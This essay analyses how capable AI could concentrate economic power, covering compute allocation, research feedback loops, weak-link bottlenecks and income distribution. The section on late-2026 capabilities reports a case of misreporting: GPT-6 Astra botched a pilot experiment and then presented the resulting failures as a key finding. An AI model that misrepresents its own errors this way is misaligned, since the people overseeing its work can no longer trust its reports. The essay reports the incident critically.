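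The argument for many independent experimenters weakens less. One developer could test 10,000 product ideas at once, but agents that run on the same model may have similar ideas. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the best of a thousand attempts is expected to be about as good as the best of 56 independent ones. A monopolist would also have less reason to launch a product that replaced one of its own. How much local knowledge still protects outside firms depends on whether AI can absorb it, as in the café model.

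Firms become more vulnerable to losing their AI supplier. A firm that loses access to a translation model can continue its other work, but one that relies on a model for all its cognitive work might have to close. A developer that could build any customer's product might also have a motive to restrict competing customers' access to its models in every market, instead of mainly in programming tools and a few others.

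Supporters of concentration argue that developers need large profits to pay for research. This argument would also be weaker if AI did the research cheaply, because a developer could recover the cost of each improvement from a smaller markup or a shorter lead over competitors. But developers might respond by doing more research, and then need as much money as before.

### What models could do in late 2026

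Some of the best evidence of ability comes from models that the public couldn't use at the time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a self-reported productivity gain of roughly fourfold from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld in April 2026. Models of that generation generally did better on AI optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solved few complex debugging problems. In September, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof, though it is unsettled who deserves credit for the approach. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted.

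Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

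In an earlier round of the test, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' ability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), who describe the error in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean a job is 65% of the way to automation, because a person still has to find and fix every mistake. But they had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch AI had partly handed the work over to AI.

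Epoch AI is one small research organisation, so its tasks may be harder or easier to automate than most. Still, the results suggest that models are much better at solving a well-defined problem than at judging what is worth doing. While that remains true, outside firms can contribute this judgment as well as customers and data.

### Sell the computing time or use it

A developer with a generally capable model and a limited number of chips can either sell computing time with the model running on them or use them to run its own agents, which would work on new products and research. The chips and electricity cost the same either way, so the choice depends on the *opportunity cost*, the income the developer gives up by not using the chips the other way. It should sell when the amount buyers will pay, minus any sales its own products would lose as a result, is more than it could earn by using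 the chips itself.

The table gives some invented figures, in dollars for each batch of computing time.

| Case | Buyers pay | Own sales lost | Other costs of selling | Net from selling | Earned by using it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery, where buyers own laboratories | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 60 | Sell |
| Software, with no close rival | 90 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 70 | Use |
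| Software, when a rival sells an equally good model | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 65 | Sell |
| The same, with rules that apply only to sales | 75 | 0 | 20 | 55 | 65 | Use |

In drug discovery, the firms that buy access to a model have laboratories, patient data and experience with regulators, so they can earn far more from it than its developer could. Outside firms with such assets will therefore keep their access even if the model is better than their staff at cognitive work. The developer could also buy the assets. The forum post *how the ai labs make profit maybe eventually* predicts that developers will earn more of their revenue by using their models themselves, and mentions Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which could help it discover drugs.

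Software needs fewer outside assets, so competition matters more. Without a close rival, the developer loses 40 in sales of its own products for each batch it sells to another software firm. If a rival sells an equally good model, the developer loses those sales whether or not it sells to the other firm, so it sells even though the price has dropped from 90 to 75.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* instead predicts that a developer with a long lead will sell its model at a high markup, while one with a narrow lead will keep its best model for its own products. A developer with a long lead would sell if buyers paid 120 instead of 90, but the more kinds of work its own agents can do, the more buyers must pay to make selling worthwhile. A developer with a narrow lead benefits from withholding its model only until a competitor catches up and sells a comparable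 one.

Regulation can lead a developer to sell its model or to keep it. The last row adds costs of 20 for safety tests before release and for liability when customers misuse the model. If these costs apply to sales but not to internal use, the developer keeps the model, and outsiders learn less about what it can do. A government could avoid this by applying the same tests to internal use. It could also require developers to sell, or forbid sales, as the US government did for foreign customers in June 2026.

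A developer will usually keep some computing power for its own projects and sell access to the rest, because returns on internal projects diminish. Microsoft already divides its chips this way. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* explains that Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, missed growth expectations because the company prioritized its own Copilot products and research. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said Azure's growth would have been above 40% if it had received all the newest chips. Stratechery also suggests that Anthropic had commercial reasons to withhold Mythos Preview, since the company was already short of chips and withholding the model prevents competitors from distilling it.

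Developers have the most reason to keep AI to themselves when it can do AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep models that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected developers to sell them. One said that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Many others pointed out that developers need revenue and have to impress investors, which is hard to do with a secret product. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the proportions may not represent the field.

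In 2026, developers mostly chose to sell access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI limited access at first, but within about three months each had made a model of the same class generally available for sale. Both were spending heavily and needed the income. If they earned enough by using their models themselves, they would be under less financial pressure to sell access.

### When AI speeds up AI research

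A developer that uses its model to build the next one may pull further ahead each time. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, calls such cycles "intelligence feedback loops" and warns that they could let one company leave its competitors behind.

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback has to be before progress keeps accelerating without any more people or chips. They measure progress by *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing. The strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers:

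strength = return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency

One estimate assumes that a 1% increase in research effort raises AI efficiency by 1%, because both have roughly tripled each year. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index, and since coding agents appeared, each extra point has made AI research about 9% more productive. A 1% gain in efficiency therefore leads to roughly another 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4% including the first 1%. This feedback speeds up progress but fades out, though it would not fade if each point raised research productivity by 15%.

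The answer could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the strength would be about 1.2, and progress would already be accelerating by itself. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% figure has been increasing, so they don't rule out acceleration in the near future.

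A leader can gain even if the feedback fades. If each point raises productivity by 9%, a model eight points better would make the same researchers and chips about twice as productive. That is about the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. The leader gets this advantage only if competitors can't use the better model, which is another reason to keep it internal. A competitor with twice as many researchers and chips could still keep up.

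Scarce computing power could limit how far the leader gets. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Economists' estimates of how well additional researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments are inconclusive. If additional researchers can't make up for it, the company with the most chips may matter more than the one with the best model.

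Returns can also diminish. Suppose training has two steps, each using half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing, training would still need half as much as before, and further progress would depend on the other step. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to cause spurts of progress that may stall when the easy improvements run out.

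Copying also limits the leader's advantage, but the same delay leaves competitors further behind when progress is fast. If followers stay four months behind, a leader that gains 15 points a year is five points ahead, while one that gains 45 points a year is 15 ahead. If the leader kept its model internal, competitors couldn't distil it, so they might fall further behind than they have while the best models were on sale.

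Even if AI research did accelerate, the rest of the economy might not. Checking whether a new training method works is easier than checking whether a company has a good strategy. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities that improve algorithms from *broad* ones that raise economic output, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones.

### Why the slowest tasks matter most

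Suppose a builder takes ten weeks to design a house and another ten to construct it. Even if AI designs the house instantly, the builder can finish only twice as many houses a year. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They found that tasks AI can't do may hold growth back, although growth could become explosive if AI did everything, including research.

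Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these bottleneck tasks "weak links". They calculate what would happen if a group of tasks became infinitely productive while the output of all the others stayed the same:

output after ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is those tasks' share of costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is low when more of one task can't make up for less of another. The table shows what output is multiplied by.

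| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, one third of costs | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of costs | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nine tenths of costs | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited productivity in tasks that make up half of costs only doubles output. If those tasks make up 90% of costs, output rises tenfold. Jones and Tonetti think the elasticity is closer to 0.3, so unlimited cognitive work would add less than a fifth to output.

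This calculation leaves out the people and machines that automation frees, whereas the builder in the house-building example uses the time saved on design to construct more houses. If all the freed people and machines moved into the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the doubling would become a fourfold rise, and the tenfold rise would become a hundredfold one. At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would then add 78% instead of 19%. Few programmers can become electricians or nurses in a month, so the smaller figures are better estimates for the first years, while the larger ones show what might be possible later.

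Jones and Tonetti also simulate how income grows over time. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in that simulation becomes infinite before 2060 unless people remain essential for some tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result mainly reflects the lack of any other limit on growth in the model. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

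Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI executives to this assumption about weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links can also delay the benefits of AI while bringing the harm forward. AI has to do nearly everything well before growth takes off, but a model that excels only at hacking could break a link everyone depends on, such as the financial system, before then.

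### Who controls the remaining tasks

The remaining tasks determine who earns the income as well as how fast output grows. If the elasticity is one half and AI makes half the tasks ten times as productive, output rises by about 82%. If competition also keeps the price of the automated tasks close to their cost, their share of spending falls from 50% to about 9%, and the other 91% goes to whoever performs the remaining tasks.

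If the remaining tasks are nursing, wiring houses and running kindergartens, most of that income could go to millions of workers, and it would matter less who owned the models. But a few owners could collect it if the bottleneck is a chip factory, a port or a licence to sell drugs. Chatterji and colleagues similarly argue that when anyone can have brilliant ideas and competitors' AI can work out how a product was made, the profits may go to whoever controls some other scarce resource.

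A developer without competitors could prevent this shift in income by charging just under what buyers used to pay people to do the automated tasks, so buyers would gain little. Competition among developers therefore still matters when AI can do nearly all cognitive work, because without it the developer also keeps the gains from tasks that are no longer scarce.

### Research by a few or automation everywhere

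A few developers might produce most of the growth by doing research with models they don't sell. They could invent a better battery and license it to every car maker without giving any of them access to the model. Ideas, like model weights, are non-rival, meaning that many firms can use the same one at once. If AI also made new ideas easier to find, growth could stay high without widespread access to models.

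The bottleneck calculations suggest that small improvements across many tasks can matter more than huge improvements in a few. With an elasticity of one half, making every task in the economy 2% more productive raises output as much as making software infinitely productive. Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern in the past. They estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if they had automated no new tasks but the machines they already had kept improving at the same rate. The estimate depends on how many tasks firms automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. It drops to 57% when the elasticity is 0.1.

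Agrawal and colleagues report Ben Jones's conclusion that an AI model able to do most of a scientist's tasks fairly well may speed up discovery more than one that does a few brilliantly, because the tasks the second model can't do well still slow research. A developer that invents many promising drugs, for example, still needs hospitals to test them.

The two sources of growth also reinforce each other. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation raises output, some of the extra output funds research, and the research improves machines until they can take over more tasks. A developer that kept its model to itself would slow automation unless it could automate most of the economy on its own. It could sell finished products instead of access, but hospitals, farms and building sites run by other people would then need to adopt them. When AI can do nearly all cognitive work, growth therefore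 depends less on giving outside inventors access to the models, but it still requires wide use of what the models produce.

### AI that works alone and AI that assists

How a developer lets people use a model may matter as much as how many people can use it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) compares autonomous AI, which can complete work alone, with AI that can only help a person do it.

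Their model begins with an economy without AI. People differ in how much they know, and each tries to solve problems of varying difficulty. Suppose a worker can solve 40% of them and an expert 90%, and that answering a question takes the expert half as long as a worker spends on a problem. The worker asks about the other 60%, so one expert can support about 3.3 workers, and together they solve 3 problems in the time each worker attempts one. Working alone, they would solve only about 2.2. Firms exist in this model so that experts can spend their time on problems that workers can't solve.

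Autonomous AI with about as much knowledge as an ordinary worker takes over routine work. The best experts supervise it and earn more. The least knowledgeable workers lose, because they compete with the AI and have to get help from weaker experts. If the AI has as much knowledge as an expert, it can also answer those workers' questions, and both the least and the most knowledgeable people gain.

AI that can only assist helps the least knowledgeable people most, since it answers their questions without competing for their jobs. But total output is lower than with autonomous AI because some computing power sits idle when nobody needs help. A later version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* uses this difference to explain seemingly conflicting evidence. In experiments with AI assistants, the weakest workers usually improved most. Yet after ChatGPT appeared, employers advertised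 fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones, as if they saw AI as a substitute for junior staff.

Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can use the AI and that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time. If one developer controlled both the AI and the computing power, it could sell only an assistant and keep the autonomous agents for its own businesses. Outside firms would get the smaller gain in output and the more equal wages, and the developer would earn the rest. A government that banned autonomous AI to protect wages would have to decide whether the ban also covered the developer's own use.

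### The incentive to invest in people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to educate their people or keep them healthy, because the money comes in anyway. Drago and Laine argue that companies and governments living on AI revenue would also have less reason to invest in people, because they would no longer need workers. They think wide ownership and use of AI would give ordinary people more economic power.

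Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and spends 50 on educating a student, which raises the student's lifetime earnings by 200. The government gets back 60 in tax, so the schooling pays for itself. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to 100, the government gets back 30 and loses 20 on each student. An employer deciding whether to train a junior lawyer would make a similar calculation.

The oil comparison has exceptions such as Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil and kept spending on its people. Voters can demand schools even if they don't pay for themselves, and education has benefits besides higher wages. A government's incentive to invest in people weakens because their work has lost value, which could happen whether one company owns the AI or a million do. Concentrated ownership makes the problem worse by leaving the government dependent on a few taxpayers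 who may be able to bargain with it. If ownership were spread widely, officials would still need the cooperation of many people to raise money.

It is uncertain whether labour would lose its value. Agrawal and colleagues summarise Pascual Restrepo's model, in which a person's wage moves towards the cost of the computing that could do the same work. If a day's work takes ten chip-hours at $2 each, employers have little reason to pay a person more than $20 for it. Wages then shrink towards zero as a share of national income, even though some people still have jobs. But if people remain essential for a few tasks, Jones and Tonetti find that the share going to owners of machines falls towards zero instead. The forecasts depend less on how intelligent AI becomes than on whether some essential work remains that it cannot do.

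### Personal access and unequal computing power

The heads of two large AI companies have said they want everyone to have access to advanced AI. Big Technology reports that when an interviewer asked Sam Altman about keeping the best models private, he said, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and called concentrated power over AI "terrifying". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that everyone should have a very capable AI to help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with using AI centrally to automate all valuable work and supporting people from its output.

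Such access would let a person get good medical advice, learn a subject or start a business without hiring anyone. But people can use a personal assistant that runs in Meta's or OpenAI's data centre only with the company's permission, and neither company has published the weights of its best model. Even if both did, people would need chips to run the models and earn anything from them.

Suppose 100 people live in an economy where AI does all the paid work, producing 1,000 a year, and five of them own all the chips. With a closed model, the developer might take 300 and the chip owners 700. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone can use the model, but running it still requires the same limited stock of chips. People bid up the rent on the chips until the five owners collect the whole 1,000 and the other 95 people earn nothing. If all 100 owned equal shares of the chips, each would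 receive 7 a year with the closed model and 10 with the open one.

The example exaggerates in some ways. Chip makers would respond to high rents by producing more chips, which would lower the rents and let users keep part of the gain. People would also benefit from cheaper goods if they had some income to spend. And although five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, millions of people own shares in those companies, directly or through pension funds. Those holdings are very unequal, and many people have none.

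The income from computing power could be spread in several ways. INET proposes publicly funded computing for smaller companies and universities, which would help them compete but wouldn't pay households directly. Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away. A government could also tax the owners of data centres and pay out the money, or buy shares in them for a public fund. Any of the last three could give people an income from AI even if the best models stayed closed, as long as developers didn't raise their fees enough to take it back.
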